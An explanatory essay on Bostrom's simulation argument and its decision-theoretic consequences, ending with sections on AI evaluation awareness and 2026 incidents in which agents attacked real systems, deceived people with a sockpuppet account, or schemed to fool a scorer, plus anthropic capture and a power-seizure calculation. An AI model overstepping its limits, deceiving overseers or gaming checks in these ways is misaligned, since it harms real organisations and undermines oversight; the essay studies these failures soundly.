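Bostrom published the simulation argument in 2003. It concerns ancestor simulations, in which a civilisation recreates its own past, or variations on it, in enough detail that the people inside are conscious. He calls a civilisation "posthuman" once its technology is mature enough to run many of them. As restated by Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, the conclusion is that at least one of these claims is true:

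1. Humanity is very likely to go extinct before it becomes posthuman.
2. Any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

Behind this is a formula for the share of all people with human-like experiences who are simulated:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × M) / (f_P × f_I × M + 1)

Here f_P is the share of civilisations at our level that survive to become posthuman, f_I is the share of those that choose to run ancestor simulations, and M is the average number of simulations each of those civilisations runs. For every real history there are f_P × f_I × M simulated ones. If each history contains about the same number of people, that number cancels out of the fraction of people who are simulated.

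M could be enormous. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene conservatively estimates that one computer could simulate all of human history a million times every second. The table assumes only a million simulations in total for each civilisation that runs them.

| Share of civilisations that run simulations (f_P × f_I) | Share of people who are simulated |
|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 99.9996% |
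| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% |

The simulation argument concludes that at least one of three claims is true: nearly every civilisation dies out early, nearly every survivor declines to run simulations, or most people like us are simulated. The argument doesn't show which one is true, and Bostrom thinks there is no strong evidence for or against any of them. He adds that many people who find one of them obvious are overconfident, since they disagree about which one it is.

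### From a share of people to a probability about oneself

Under Bostrom's "bland indifference principle", people who have no information about whether they are simulated should set the probability that they are equal to the share of people with experiences like theirs who are simulated. The prisoners who gave 90 percent to being in a blue cell reasoned the same way. The principle assumes less than the self-sampling assumption (SSA) because it compares a person only with people whose experiences are indistinguishable from their own, so nobody has to decide whether chimpanzees or superintelligent computers belong in the reference class.

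People inside a simulation of our century would see, as we do, that nobody had built one. This weakens the common reply that we must belong to an early generation because such simulations don't exist yet. Bostrom says that if everyone in this position guessed that they lived in an early generation, nearly all of them would be wrong.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson attacked the indifference step in *Are You a Sim?* (2003). He argued that someone with particular information about whether he has a property should be guided by that information, however common the property is. A man who remembers buying a theatre ticket shouldn't conclude that he is probably an actor, even if most people in the theatre are actors. Bostrom restricts the step to people with no such information to avoid this problem, but that leaves the question of whether we have such information about being simulated.

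Saad's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023) lists some candidates from the literature, including the apparent immensity of our universe and the fact that we haven't yet created simulated beings. We can account for such information by changing the count. If most simulations contained only a village under a painted sky, their inhabitants would not have experiences like ours, so we should not include them in M.

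The step also assumes that simulated people have experiences. Greene says that most philosophers of mind believe a mind can run on any material with the right computational structure. If they are wrong, nobody with experiences like ours is simulated. An advisor that is 60 percent confident in their view can't consistently be more than 60 percent confident that humanity is simulated.

Carlsmith's thesis raises a different worry, that the argument undermines its own evidence. We think civilisations could run many simulations because of what we have observed about physics and computers. If we are simulated, those observations describe a simulated world, and the computers outside it may be nothing like ours. Bostrom answers that at least one of the three claims is true whether or not we are simulated. If we are, the third claim is true. If we aren't, our observations are trustworthy and the usual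 argument applies.

Saad adds that evidence can matter even when it casts doubt on itself. A pilot who concludes that he is short of oxygen has reason to distrust his own reasoning, including that conclusion, but he would be foolish to ignore the conclusion.

These replies defend the claim that one of the three possibilities holds, but they don't support any particular probability for the third. The estimate of M came from physics as we observe it, so anyone who becomes 99 percent sure of being simulated has much less reason to trust the estimate that led to that conclusion.

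### How probable it is

Harris's *Summary*, a short account of Thomas's work on this subject, points out that Bostrom's argument can be no stronger than our belief that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people. Thomas's *Simulation Expectation* (2024) presents a new argument that we are much more likely to be simulated than not, and says that this argument overcomes some objections to Bostrom's.

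An advisor that adopts the self-indication assumption (SIA), perhaps to solve the Sleeping Beauty problem, can become practically certain that we are simulated even if it doubts that simulated people exist. Suppose it gives a probability of 10 percent to a world with a million simulated people for each real one, and 90 percent to a world with none. On Bostrom's reasoning, the probability that we are simulated is just under 10 percent. SIA gives the first world about a million times more weight relative to the second, which raises the probability to 99.999 percent.

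*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, a paper in the journal *Analysis*, argues that we are unlikely to be living in a simulation. A simulation runs on someone's computer, so its owners can switch it off. If people inside it ran simulations of their own, and the people inside those did the same, the computing load would grow until the original computer failed or its owners stepped in. Any civilisation that can't rule out being simulated would therefore risk its own existence by running simulations. The paper concludes that posthuman civilisations will probably refuse to run them, which makes the second claim likely and the third unlikely.

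One objection is that people are reckless, as climate change and nuclear weapons seem to show. The paper replies that in those cases each country can gain by refusing restraint while others accept it, whereas a civilisation that declines to run simulations protects itself directly.

But almost every civilisation would have to refuse to run simulations for it to be unlikely that we are in one. If one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, and only one in ten thousand of those runs a million simulations, half of all people like us are still simulated. Greene notes that the technology may become so cheap that individuals could decide for themselves whether to run simulations. Saad thinks that only a civilisation with central control or nearly universal compliance could stop them. The danger of running simulations is a reason to lower the probability that we are in one, but it doesn't make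 that probability negligible.

Philosophers' published estimates of the probability that we are simulated are far below certainty. According to *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Bostrom put it at about 20 percent in 2005 and David Chalmers put it at about 25 percent in 2022. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks it highly improbable that we are simulated, but thinks the possibility is worth taking into account in practice. Greene reads Bostrom's advice to split one's confidence among the three claims as implying a probability of about one-third. Bostrom now says only that the probability is "substantial", because he thinks a number could suggest false precision.

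Saad estimates that if technological progress continues, there is a 60 percent chance that large simulations with conscious minds become feasible, and if they do, a 75 percent chance that somebody runs thousands of them. Together these give a 45 percent chance of this happening, but that figure includes simulations of beings quite unlike us. These numbers are personal judgments, and nobody has a way to check them.

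Wei Dai, whose ideas about decision theory have been influential on the forum LessWrong, doesn't think a probability is the right way to represent this uncertainty. In 2010 he proposed thinking of oneself as all of one's copies, simulated or not. He added that someone who cared most about the consequences of the unsimulated copy's choices could act mostly as if it were the only one. Fifteen years later he considers his influence through simulated copies about as important as his influence in unsimulated worlds, for four reasons:

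- There are probably universes with far more computing power than ours, and so more simulations that contain him.
- Simulators could have many motives besides interest in their ancestors, such as entertainment, altruism, collecting philosophical ideas, or learning what superintelligences elsewhere are like.
- His own life has been fortunate in ways that seem more likely in a simulation.
- Humanity is heading into the age of advanced AI without its decision makers paying attention to important ideas, so there is less to gain from trying to influence the real world.

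Dai describes his first reason as a best guess on a subject that is very difficult to reason about. His third may be reasonable for him but is no evidence for most other people. Bostrom similarly suggests that simulators might prefer to simulate famous people in detail, though he calls this kind of reasoning murky. Dai's last reason concerns where he can do good and isn't evidence that he is simulated. His response is mild. He writes with possible simulators in mind as an extra audience.

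Bostrom says that, to a first approximation, we should act as we would if we weren't simulated, including brushing our teeth and being kind. Other writers see reasons in the simulation argument to change our behavior more, and an advisor could take each of these reasons too far.

### Discounting the future

Simulations may not run for long. Saad points out that even a tiny constant chance of shutdown each year reduces the expected value of the distant future much more than that of the next few decades. With an annual chance of one in 1,000, a simulated civilisation would have a 37 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000.

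An advisor that applied these figures directly would tell a government to ignore everything after the next few thousand years. This would be a mistake because it leaves out the possibility that we aren't simulated. If the probability of being simulated is 25 percent, there is a 75 percent chance that nobody can shut us down, so shutdown risk can reduce the value of the distant future by at most a quarter. Survival is also evidence about the risk, as it was for volcanoes. If humanity were still here after 1,000 years, the probability of being in a simulation with this shutdown rate would have fallen from 25 percent to about 11 percent.

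Tomasik's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) gives a stronger argument for discounting the future. It compares the good people can do by trying to shape the far future with the good they can do by helping those alive now. Many altruists think trying to shape the far future does perhaps 10^30 times as much good, because the future could contain so many minds. Tomasik cares mainly about reducing suffering. His short-term example is replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects suffer, and his far-future example is spreading the idea that simulating whole ecosystems would be wrong.

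Let E be the amount of conscious experience on Earth over the next century or two, and N the amount that an average civilisation like ours will create in its long future. Let F be the fraction of N that goes into simulating planets like ours, which are almost ready to settle space. On average, there is an amount N × F of simulated experience for every E on a real planet of this kind. Using SSA, the probability that we are on a real one is:

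P(real) = E / (E + N × F)

Two more quantities describe how much an act can achieve. T is the importance of influencing a unit of future experience compared with a unit of present experience. The two may differ in importance because future experience may be more intense or easier to control. D is a discount for how hard it is to influence the far future at all.

An act aimed at the far future has a value of N × T × D, but only if our planet is real, because Tomasik assumes that simulated ones have no long future. An act aimed at the short term has a value of E in both cases, as long as the simulation lasts a few decades and includes most of Earth's inhabitants. If L is the expected value of the long-term act and S that of the short-term one, then:

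L / S = P(real) × N × T × D / E = T × D / (E/N + F)

If the future is enormous, E/N is practically zero and the ratio is T × D / F, so the size of the future cancels out. A future twice as large would be worth twice as much, but it would also contain twice as many simulated Earths, so we would be only about half as likely to be on a real one.

Tomasik puts rough numbers on the other terms:

- **D is one in 1,000.** It is hard to tell whether an act will help in the long run, and later generations or AI systems may undo whatever we achieve.
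- **T is 10,000.** Perhaps 0.01 percent of future experience will be 100 million times as intense as ours.
- **F is one in a million.** Perhaps 0.01 percent of future experience will be in ancestor simulations of some kind, and 1 percent of that will cover a period like ours.

The table shows how the size of the future stops mattering with these values.

| Future experience as a multiple of present experience (N/E) | L/S if nobody simulates us | L/S if F is one in a million |
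|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,990 |
| 1 million | 10 million | 5 million |
| 10^30 | 10^31 | 10 million |
| 10^40 | 10^41 | 10 million |

By Tomasik's estimate, targeting the far future is still about ten million times better than targeting the short term. He says it will probably stay several orders of magnitude better after more careful analysis, but he thinks it is too early to be sure. If future experience is no more intense than ours and no easier to influence (T = 1), the ratio falls to 1,000. Helping people now would be better only if F, the share of advanced civilisations' conscious computation spent on planets in our situation, were above 0.1 percent.

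Some people would reject the calculation because they doubt that simulations like ours exist. Suppose there is only a 1 percent chance that F is one in a million, and otherwise it is zero. Someone who thinks of themselves as a single individual is then at least 99 percent likely to be real, and the ratio returns to about 10^31. Tomasik rejects this way of counting because he thinks a person's choice determines what all their copies do, so every simulation repeats any short-term help they give. The ratio is then about one billion. Deciding for all one's copies is disputed, and if simulations are unlikely, most of the dampening depends on it.

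Critics could raise two other objections. One is that many identical copies of a person may matter little more than one, in which case repeating the same help in a million simulations adds little. Tomasik thinks this view is wrong. The other is that most simulations may run for billions of years, which would give their inhabitants long futures too. Tomasik replies that a civilisation can't simulate more future experience than its computing power allows, and would probably simulate far less. He also expects simulations to resemble programs on present-day computers, most of which finish quickly while a few run for a long time.

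An advisor could use this calculation to recommend drastic steps, such as closing seed banks or ending research into making advanced AI safe, so that a government could spend the money on current needs. The advisor would be wrong to conclude that the future doesn't count because its size cancels out. Tomasik's numbers reduce the future's lead from 31 orders of magnitude to seven. The case for spending on pandemics hardly depends on this dispute, because that spending saves people who are alive now, whether or not they are simulated.

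### Avoiding research for fear of termination

If simulated worlds can end, some actions may make them more likely to end. Greene applies this idea to research that runs ancestor simulations or tests whether we are in one.

He illustrates the danger of running them with the example of a computer scientist called Margaret. She has written a program that will replay her past millions of times, with small changes in each run. To prevent endless simulations within simulations, the program deletes any simulated Margaret who decides to run it. The results would be immensely rewarding to see. But if she runs the program, copies of her who have the same reasons will presumably run it too, and she is almost certainly one of those copies.

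Greene gives a value of +1 to running the program as the real Margaret, −1 to running it as a simulated one, and 0 to leaving it alone. Under evidential decision theory, the value of an act depends on everything the act is evidence for. Running the program is strong evidence that Margaret is simulated, so its expected value is close to −1 and she should refrain. Under causal decision theory, only what the act causes matters, and the recommendation is unstable. Running the program is worthwhile if Margaret thinks the chance of being deleted is below one-half, but her estimate of that chance should rise and fall with her confidence that she will run it.

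If Margaret refrains for reasons that the real Margaret shares, there are no simulated Margarets, and she can infer that she is real. Greene thinks humanity should likewise start by refraining from creating ancestor simulations and believing that it isn't in one. He acknowledges that our case is less clear than hers, because we don't know that simulators would end a world that ran its own simulations, and they may not reason as we do.

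Greene makes a separate argument against testing whether we live in a simulation. In 2012, physicists led by Martin Savage suggested that a crude simulation might leave traces in the highest-energy cosmic rays. Greene thinks that simulators are at least as likely to be doing research as seeking entertainment. Researchers studying the causes of the First World War, for example, would run history many times under different starting conditions. If the inhabitants of one run discovered that they were simulated, and this changed the course of events, the run would no longer show what happens in a real world, and the simulators might shut it down.

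Greene compares an experiment to test whether we live in a simulation to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. If the gun doesn't fire, the player has learned little, and if it does, he can't use what he has learned. Similarly, an experiment could never prove that we aren't simulated, because a simulation could contain any observation. Greene's other premise is that running an experiment is irrational unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us. He says that even a 0.001 percent chance of disaster at the Large Hadron Collider would have called for extreme benefits to justify the research.

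Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 25 percent chance that we are simulated, a 1 percent chance that an experiment would reveal it, and a 10 percent chance that the simulators would respond by shutting us down. The risk that the experiment gets us shut down is then 0.025 percent, or 25 times the collider figure. With eight billion people now alive, the expected loss is two million lives. Bostrom agrees that we should probably not run a decisive experiment, though he thinks one would be hard to design because the simulators could fake the results. An advisor that was sure of these numbers would recommend closing the observatories.

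The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Andrew Latham disagree with Greene about experiments. They argue that our simulators may be simulated too, or suspect that they are, and so may want to know what happens when a society finds out it is simulated. In a world with three levels, one real and two simulated, we could be on either simulated level, and our simulators are real in only one of those cases. With more levels, they are even less likely to be real.

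Braddon-Mitchell and Latham also doubt that the discovery would change much. People would still face wars and climate change, and many already believe that an agent created the world. Even if the discovery did disrupt society, the simulators could learn from it, because people in a real world might come to the same belief by mistake, for example after a faulty experiment. This point is persuasive, since researchers who study how societies react to beliefs would have no obvious reason to discard such a case.

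Finally, they argue that caution doesn't favour either choice. Simulators interested in this discovery might shut down worlds that seem unlikely to make it. Someone who avoids the experiment for fear that running it will lead to a shutdown should also worry that avoiding it will. In the calculation above, the experiment adds no risk if a world that never runs it is just as likely to be shut down for that reason.

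Drastic advice therefore comes from imagining one motive for the simulators and ignoring the opposite one. Greene says that his argument differs from Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite. His appeals only to finite stakes and a specific hypothesis. The difference is real, but with finite stakes the answer depends on the probabilities, and nobody has evidence about how simulators respond to experiments. Physicists who worried about colliders did have evidence about the risk, because planets and stars had survived cosmic rays for billions of years.

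Saad's list of possible shutdown triggers shows how many motives an advisor could choose from:

| What might lead to shutdown | What an advisor might recommend |
|---|---|
| We use too much computing power | Limit computers and population |
| We create a superintelligence that could escape | Stop advanced AI |
| Our world becomes boring | Do something spectacular |
| We win the game that we are part of | Avoid final success |
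| Our world contains too much suffering | Reduce suffering |
| We find out that we are simulated | Stop certain experiments |

Some of these recommendations conflict. Limiting population and computing might make the world safer from the first trigger but more boring. Reducing suffering is worth doing anyway. The other recommendations would be expensive if an advisor applied them to a whole economy, while dropping one cosmic-ray experiment would cost little. Greene doesn't extend his argument to technology in general. He says even the most sophisticated technology of other kinds needs a limited and predictable amount of computation, whereas simulations within simulations could grow without limit.

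### Seeking termination

Saad also considers whether people might ever have a reason to bring about a shutdown of the simulation. If the future is likely to be worse than nothing, a shutdown might be what he calls an escape hatch. His examples are a world in which people have created digital minds whose suffering no amount of good could make up for, and one in which probes have begun to spread simple life across the galaxy, so that evolution repeats its horrors on many planets. In such a case, Saad says, an attempt might be worthwhile even if there is only a small probability that we are simulated and a still smaller one that the attempt would work.

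He describes another argument, for people who think additional goods matter less the more goods already exist, while additional suffering always matters equally. If we aren't simulated, trying to trigger a shutdown has no effect and we lose little. If we are simulated, the world outside probably already contains a great many goods, so the goods in our future add little value, while the suffering in it counts in full. The argument therefore seems to favour trying.

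The claim that a failed attempt does little harm is doubtful, because several of the possible triggers are harmful in themselves. Someone who tried to provoke the simulators by causing suffering would have caused real suffering whether or not anyone was watching, and someone who tried to exhaust the simulators' computer might have to build the systems that made the future dangerous.

Saad warns that attempting a shutdown too soon could be a grave moral error, even when the evidence suggests shutdown is the best option. He compares the situation to a slowly leaking ship. Jumping overboard with a life vest may be the best plan at the moment, but someone may still repair the leak or launch a lifeboat, and a passenger who has already jumped can't benefit from either.

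Waiting can be better than an immediate shutdown even when the future's expected value is negative. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the future is worth −10 and a 40 percent chance that it is worth +12. Its expected value is −1.2, so an immediate shutdown, worth 0, looks better. But suppose that people can learn which future they face by waiting ten years, and that waiting reduces the value by 0.5. If they then shut the world down only in the bad case, the expected value of waiting is 0.4 × 12 − 0.5 = 4.3. This assumes that shutdown will still be possible, which an advisor might doubt. If there is only a 50 percent chance that it will be possible in the bad case, waiting is worth 4.8 − 3 − 0.5 = 1.3, which is still more than an immediate shutdown.

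The mistake behind the drastic advice is to compare only shutting down with never shutting down, and to leave out the option of waiting to find out more. This mistake becomes worse when many people or machines can act independently. Saad cites the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for something to happen too often when any one of many well-meaning agents can do it alone. If each of a hundred advisors independently had a 1 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it was time to shut down, the chance of at least one making that mistake would be about 63 percent.

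Part of the case for shutdown doesn't depend on simulations. Saad notes that every world ends eventually, that some last generation will lose its lives and projects, and that it is hard to see why, impartially, it would be worse if that generation were ours. An advisor that accepted this and also believed the future was bad would have the same reason to favour any other cause of extinction. Because the simulators may not exist, it might then look for a more reliable method than provoking them.

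## AI systems that judge their own surroundings to be simulated

AI systems spend some of their time in artificial surroundings, whereas the idea that people live in a simulation is speculative. Developers train AI systems on invented tasks, and evaluators place them in fictional companies with made-up emails and computer networks. The same model then works for customers in a huge number of separate runs. A run often starts with no memory of the others, and good tests resemble real work, so a model may have only a few clues about whether its actions have real consequences.

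An AI system can be wrong in either direction about whether its surroundings are simulated. Suppose a health ministry with an AI advisor holds an exercise with a made-up outbreak. If the advisor takes the exercise for reality, it might send an emergency warning to hospitals. If it takes a real outbreak for an exercise, it might recommend something bold to impress the examiners, or do careless work because it thinks its advice has no real consequences.

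### Estimating whether a run is a test

Consider an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, that has to break into a practice network as a security exercise. In each run it comes across one computer that might belong to a real company. Let r be the share of runs in which it does, and let t be the share of practice computers that look just as convincing as real ones. If real computers always look real, Bayes' rule gives:

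P(real | looks real) = r / (r + (1 − r) × t)

Suppose breaking into a practice computer is worth 1 unit to an agent, and breaking into a real one does 1,000 units of harm. The agent should then break in only if the chance that the computer is real is below about 0.1 percent.

| Share of runs that are tests | Chance that this computer is real | Expected harm of going ahead | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
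| 90% | 36% | 357 | Stop |
| 99% | 4.8% | 48 | Stop |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 5 | Stop |
| 99.99% | 0.05% | 0.5 | Go ahead |

In the second row, the agent is right to be 95 percent sure that it is in a test, but it would still be wrong to go ahead. Of a million such runs, 10,000 involve a real computer, and an agent that attacked whenever a test seemed more likely than not would attack all 10,000.

Suppose the true share of tests is 99 percent, but the agent has read an instruction that everything it meets is simulated, so it uses 99.99 percent. It then goes ahead with an act whose expected harm is actually about 50 times its expected benefit. Its values and arithmetic are fine, and its only error is overestimating the chance that it is in a test.

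That estimate is hard to get right because it depends on which runs the agent counts. A popular chatbot probably has far more conversations with real users than with evaluators, while nearly all runs of an unreleased research model may be tests. If the agent doesn't know how much testing goes on, it also needs an anthropic rule. Suppose a developer flips a fair coin and gives a model one test and one real run if it lands heads, or 9,999 tests and one real run if it lands tails. Before the agent looks at any clues, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives about a 25 percent chance that its run is real. The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives about 0.02 percent, because it gives more weight to the world with more runs. With the stakes above, the agent stops if it uses SSA and goes ahead if it uses SIA.

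The benefit of 1 may be the least justified number in the example. People test a model to find out what it would do in reality, so a model that behaves as it would in reality gives them what they want. Even in an exercise where the task is to attack something, the model loses little by asking whether a particular computer belongs to the exercise.

### What models register and what they state

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier signs of it. During a test of information retrieval, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus remarked without prompting that it might be in a test. Other researchers found that a later model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, could pick out tests of alignment and often understood exactly what they were for.

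A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can carry information that its output doesn't mention. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured both stated and internal signs of evaluation awareness in six models whose internals are open to researchers. For the internal signs, they compared each model's activations on 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt introduced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The average difference gave a direction in the space of activations, and they checked how well it separated ordinary user conversations from benchmark questions.

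AUROC measures this separation as the chance that the signal ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Every model scored above 0.7 at its best layer, though some layers did worse than chance. The models therefore hold information that separates the two kinds of prompt, but this doesn't establish that they believe they are in a test, because questions from an honesty benchmark also differ from user conversations in style and subject.

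To measure stated evaluation awareness, Heidari and colleagues sampled three answers from each model to each of 1,000 questions from the honesty benchmark. Another AI model graded every answer from 0, for no sign of evaluation awareness, to 3, for an answer strategically adapted to being tested.

| Model | Answers with any sign of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% |
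| Qwen3-32B | 5.3% |
| Olmo3-7B | 3.2% |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.3% |
| Nemotron3-49B | 0.2% |

Nearly all of the signs were weak or ambiguous. The grader had instructions to choose the lower grade when in doubt, so the figures may be somewhat low. The figures don't rise steadily with model size, since the largest model showed the fewest signs.

The internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 for every model, and for four of the six it was no stronger than the correlation with a random direction. The signal does have some influence, though. When the researchers added it to the activations of four models, the average grade rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points, depending on the model. The absence of any mention of a test is therefore poor evidence that a model is treating the situation as real.

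Training seems to increase both measures. In Olmo3-32B, signs of evaluation awareness appeared in 0.9 percent of answers before the training stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, and in 6.1 percent after them. The internal signal was already present before those stages but separated the prompts better after the first one.

These models are small by 2026 standards, and the most capable ones may differ. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment. The evaluator considered its own results unreliable because the model had so often stated that it was in a test.

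### Real systems taken for part of an exercise

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. In six of them, its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests.

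Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the chance that a real-looking computer is real could be much higher. Most runs may never have come across a computer that seemed to be outside the practice network, and an agent that has found one should compare itself only with the other runs that did.

The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the target as real in all four, but it continued each time. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for the other two runs in general terms, but does not describe the reasoning in each.

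Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems then ran. Early on, it noted that this would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the calendar said 2026 and partly because it didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the identity of the websites it visited. When real machines began installing the package, it took them for scripted characters.

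In 2026, a computer showing that year was not evidence of a simulation, because real computers showed it too. A model's knowledge comes mostly from text written before its training ended, so it may always judge the present date implausibly late. If it treated a late date as proof of a test, it would mistake every real use for a test.

The third model, an unreleased research system, also began by assuming that everything was simulated. It later noticed that the computer it had entered had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the computer was real, and stopped. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. It also says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed.

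The agents' beliefs are harder to establish in a case reported by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security exercise by seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the attempts had caused real-world harm.

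In a blog post about the incident, the software developer Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report. According to the diagram, the agent appeared to believe, mistakenly, that this project was connected to its task. When someone warned publicly that the code was harmful, the agent posted a denial and prepared a supporting comment from a second account, timed to look independent.

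This deception doesn't show whether the agent thought it was deceiving a real person or a character in the exercise. AISI says that it can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and that its analysis so far gives a mixed picture. It also points to faulty instructions as another cause. In some runs they led the agent to think no permitted solution existed, though agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

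OpenAI's agents misbehaved on a much larger scale that July, when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. It found that about 1,200 agents shared messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking a security test in which many tasks were impossible, and were mostly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

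In the records METR checked for this, agents often wrote that their behaviour was unintended, and METR found no case in which one concluded that the attack was a legitimate part of the task. One agent reasoned that it was authorised to attack only its assigned target. Another described what it had found as a real security breach. But METR doesn't report how many agents thought Hugging Face's systems were real, and none of its twelve searches of the full set of records was for a belief that those systems were simulated.

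The agents were clearly wrong about another part of their surroundings. After reading a paper about the test, they believed a scorer would review their records and fail any agent that had obtained the answer improperly, but OpenAI had set up no such check. Agents worked out how to compute the answers within hours and could have received full marks by submitting them. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer they expected.

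Mistaking reality for a simulation explains only some of this misbehaviour. It fits Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's tests well, but Opus 4.7's only in part, since that model recognised real systems and carried on. For OpenAI's agents, the best-supported account is that they knew they were out of bounds and continued because they wanted to pass.

### Anthropic capture

Some writers have hoped that an AI's doubts about its surroundings could make it safer. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a possibility he calls anthropic capture, in which an AI assigns a substantial probability to being simulated and behaves in whatever way it thinks the simulators will reward.

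Bostrom argues that an AI in the early stages of its rise would be especially prone to judging its surroundings to be simulated. Such an AI uses only a small part of one planet's resources, so a mature civilisation could easily simulate many like it. An early AI that reasoned this way might hesitate to seize power in case its world was a test of its character. He remarks that a line in the sand enforced only by an imaginary simulator might restrain such an AI better than a thick steel door.

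A small calculation shows when this could work. Suppose an AI gives a 10 percent probability to being in a simulation whose owners give it everything it wants if it cooperates with people and nothing if it seizes control. In the real world, seizing control would give it everything it wants, which counts as 1. Suppose that its goals are modest, so that cooperating in the real world gives it 0.9. Then:

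cooperate: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.91

seize control: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90

The AI cooperates, but only by a small margin. If its goal is to use as many stars as possible, cooperating in the real world gives it almost nothing, so the value of cooperating falls to about 0.10 and the AI seizes control. Anthropic capture therefore works best on AIs with goals that are easy to satisfy, and these AIs are not the most dangerous ones.

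The calculation also assumes that the simulators reward cooperation. If half of them reward boldness instead, seizing control is worth more than cooperating even for the modest AI (0.95 versus 0.86). Nobody has evidence about what simulators want, as the disagreement over experiments that might reveal a simulation showed, so a captured AI might just as easily conclude that its simulators wanted a dramatic story.

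The incidents of 2026 are a warning. Believing it was in a simulation made Mythos 5 less careful, because the people who set up its exercise had asked it to break into things. OpenAI's agents believed, as Bostrom's AI might, in an imaginary judge that would punish cheating, and at least a fifth of them showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records to fool it. These systems are far from the superintelligence Bostrom had in mind, and a simulator that controls everything would be harder to fool than a scorer. Still, fear of a judge gave those agents a reason only to appear honest.

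Anthropic capture could also lead a well-meaning advisor to give bad advice. Suppose the ministry's advisor cares about patients but thinks it is probably in a test of its caution. It might recommend what would look most responsible to an observer, such as closing every school, instead of what would save the most lives. If the ministry is real and follows this advice, people will die who could have been saved.

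### Simulators inside an idealised predictor

In the 2016 blog post *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that hypothetical simulators could sway even an ideal method of prediction. The method, due to Ray Solomonoff, considers every computer program that might be producing the data. It gives each n-bit program a starting weight of 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight. These starting weights are called the universal prior. The method then discards programs that disagree with the data and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest.

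Suppose the data come from a camera in a government laboratory. One program that fits them describes the laws of our universe and then points to the camera. But other short programs describe other universes, and some of those may contain intelligent beings. Christiano's argument then runs as follows:

1. The beings work out that someone, somewhere, may be making important decisions with the universal prior.
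2. They choose a conspicuous place in their own universe, which a short program can point to, and write a sequence of data there.
3. The sequence copies what our camera would record, so the program that reads it makes the same correct predictions as the honest one.
4. At a moment when a decision depends on the prediction, the sequence changes to whatever would lead the decision maker to serve the beings' goals.

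Past accuracy can't expose such a program before it deviates, because its predictions are correct up to that point. The program with the shorter description gets more weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing either our physical laws or the beings' takes 400 bits, and that pointing to our camera takes another 200, for a total of 600. The beings' program needs perhaps 50 bits to point to their conspicuous place and 100 to specify which of the many possible cameras they are copying, for a total of 550. It then outweighs the honest program by 2^50, or about a million billion to one. If specifying the camera takes 160 bits instead, the beings' total is 610, and the honest program outweighs theirs by about a thousand to one.

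Christiano thought the beings had a real advantage because they could ignore most possible cameras and copy only those on which important decisions depend, while a program that simulates our universe directly has to pick out our camera from everything in it. But nobody can calculate the lengths of the two programs, and a change of a few dozen bits reverses the conclusion.

One objection is that no computer can run the universal prior, because it requires considering every possible program. The beings live in universes that a program can describe, so they could never watch anyone use it. They could only reason about approximations, and it is unclear why they would devote resources to a decision maker that may not exist. Defenders answer that the argument needs only a few civilisations with resources to spare.

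A more practical objection is that real AI systems don't predict in this way. Developers adjust the weights of networks that are too small to contain a simulated civilisation. A penalty on programs that take a long time to run would also apply to those that simulate the beings, although it would apply to a full simulation of our own universe too.

The problem may not be limited to the universal prior. David Matolcsi argued in 2024 that it is a special case of the simulation argument. Any careful reasoner who thinks manipulative simulators outnumber real worlds in its position should expect its observations to mislead it when the stakes are highest. If he is right, switching to another method of prediction doesn't help, and the advisor still has to decide how seriously to take simulators. An advisor that took them very seriously would give sensible forecasts on ordinary days but strange ones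 just before an irreversible decision, when a government would rely on it most.

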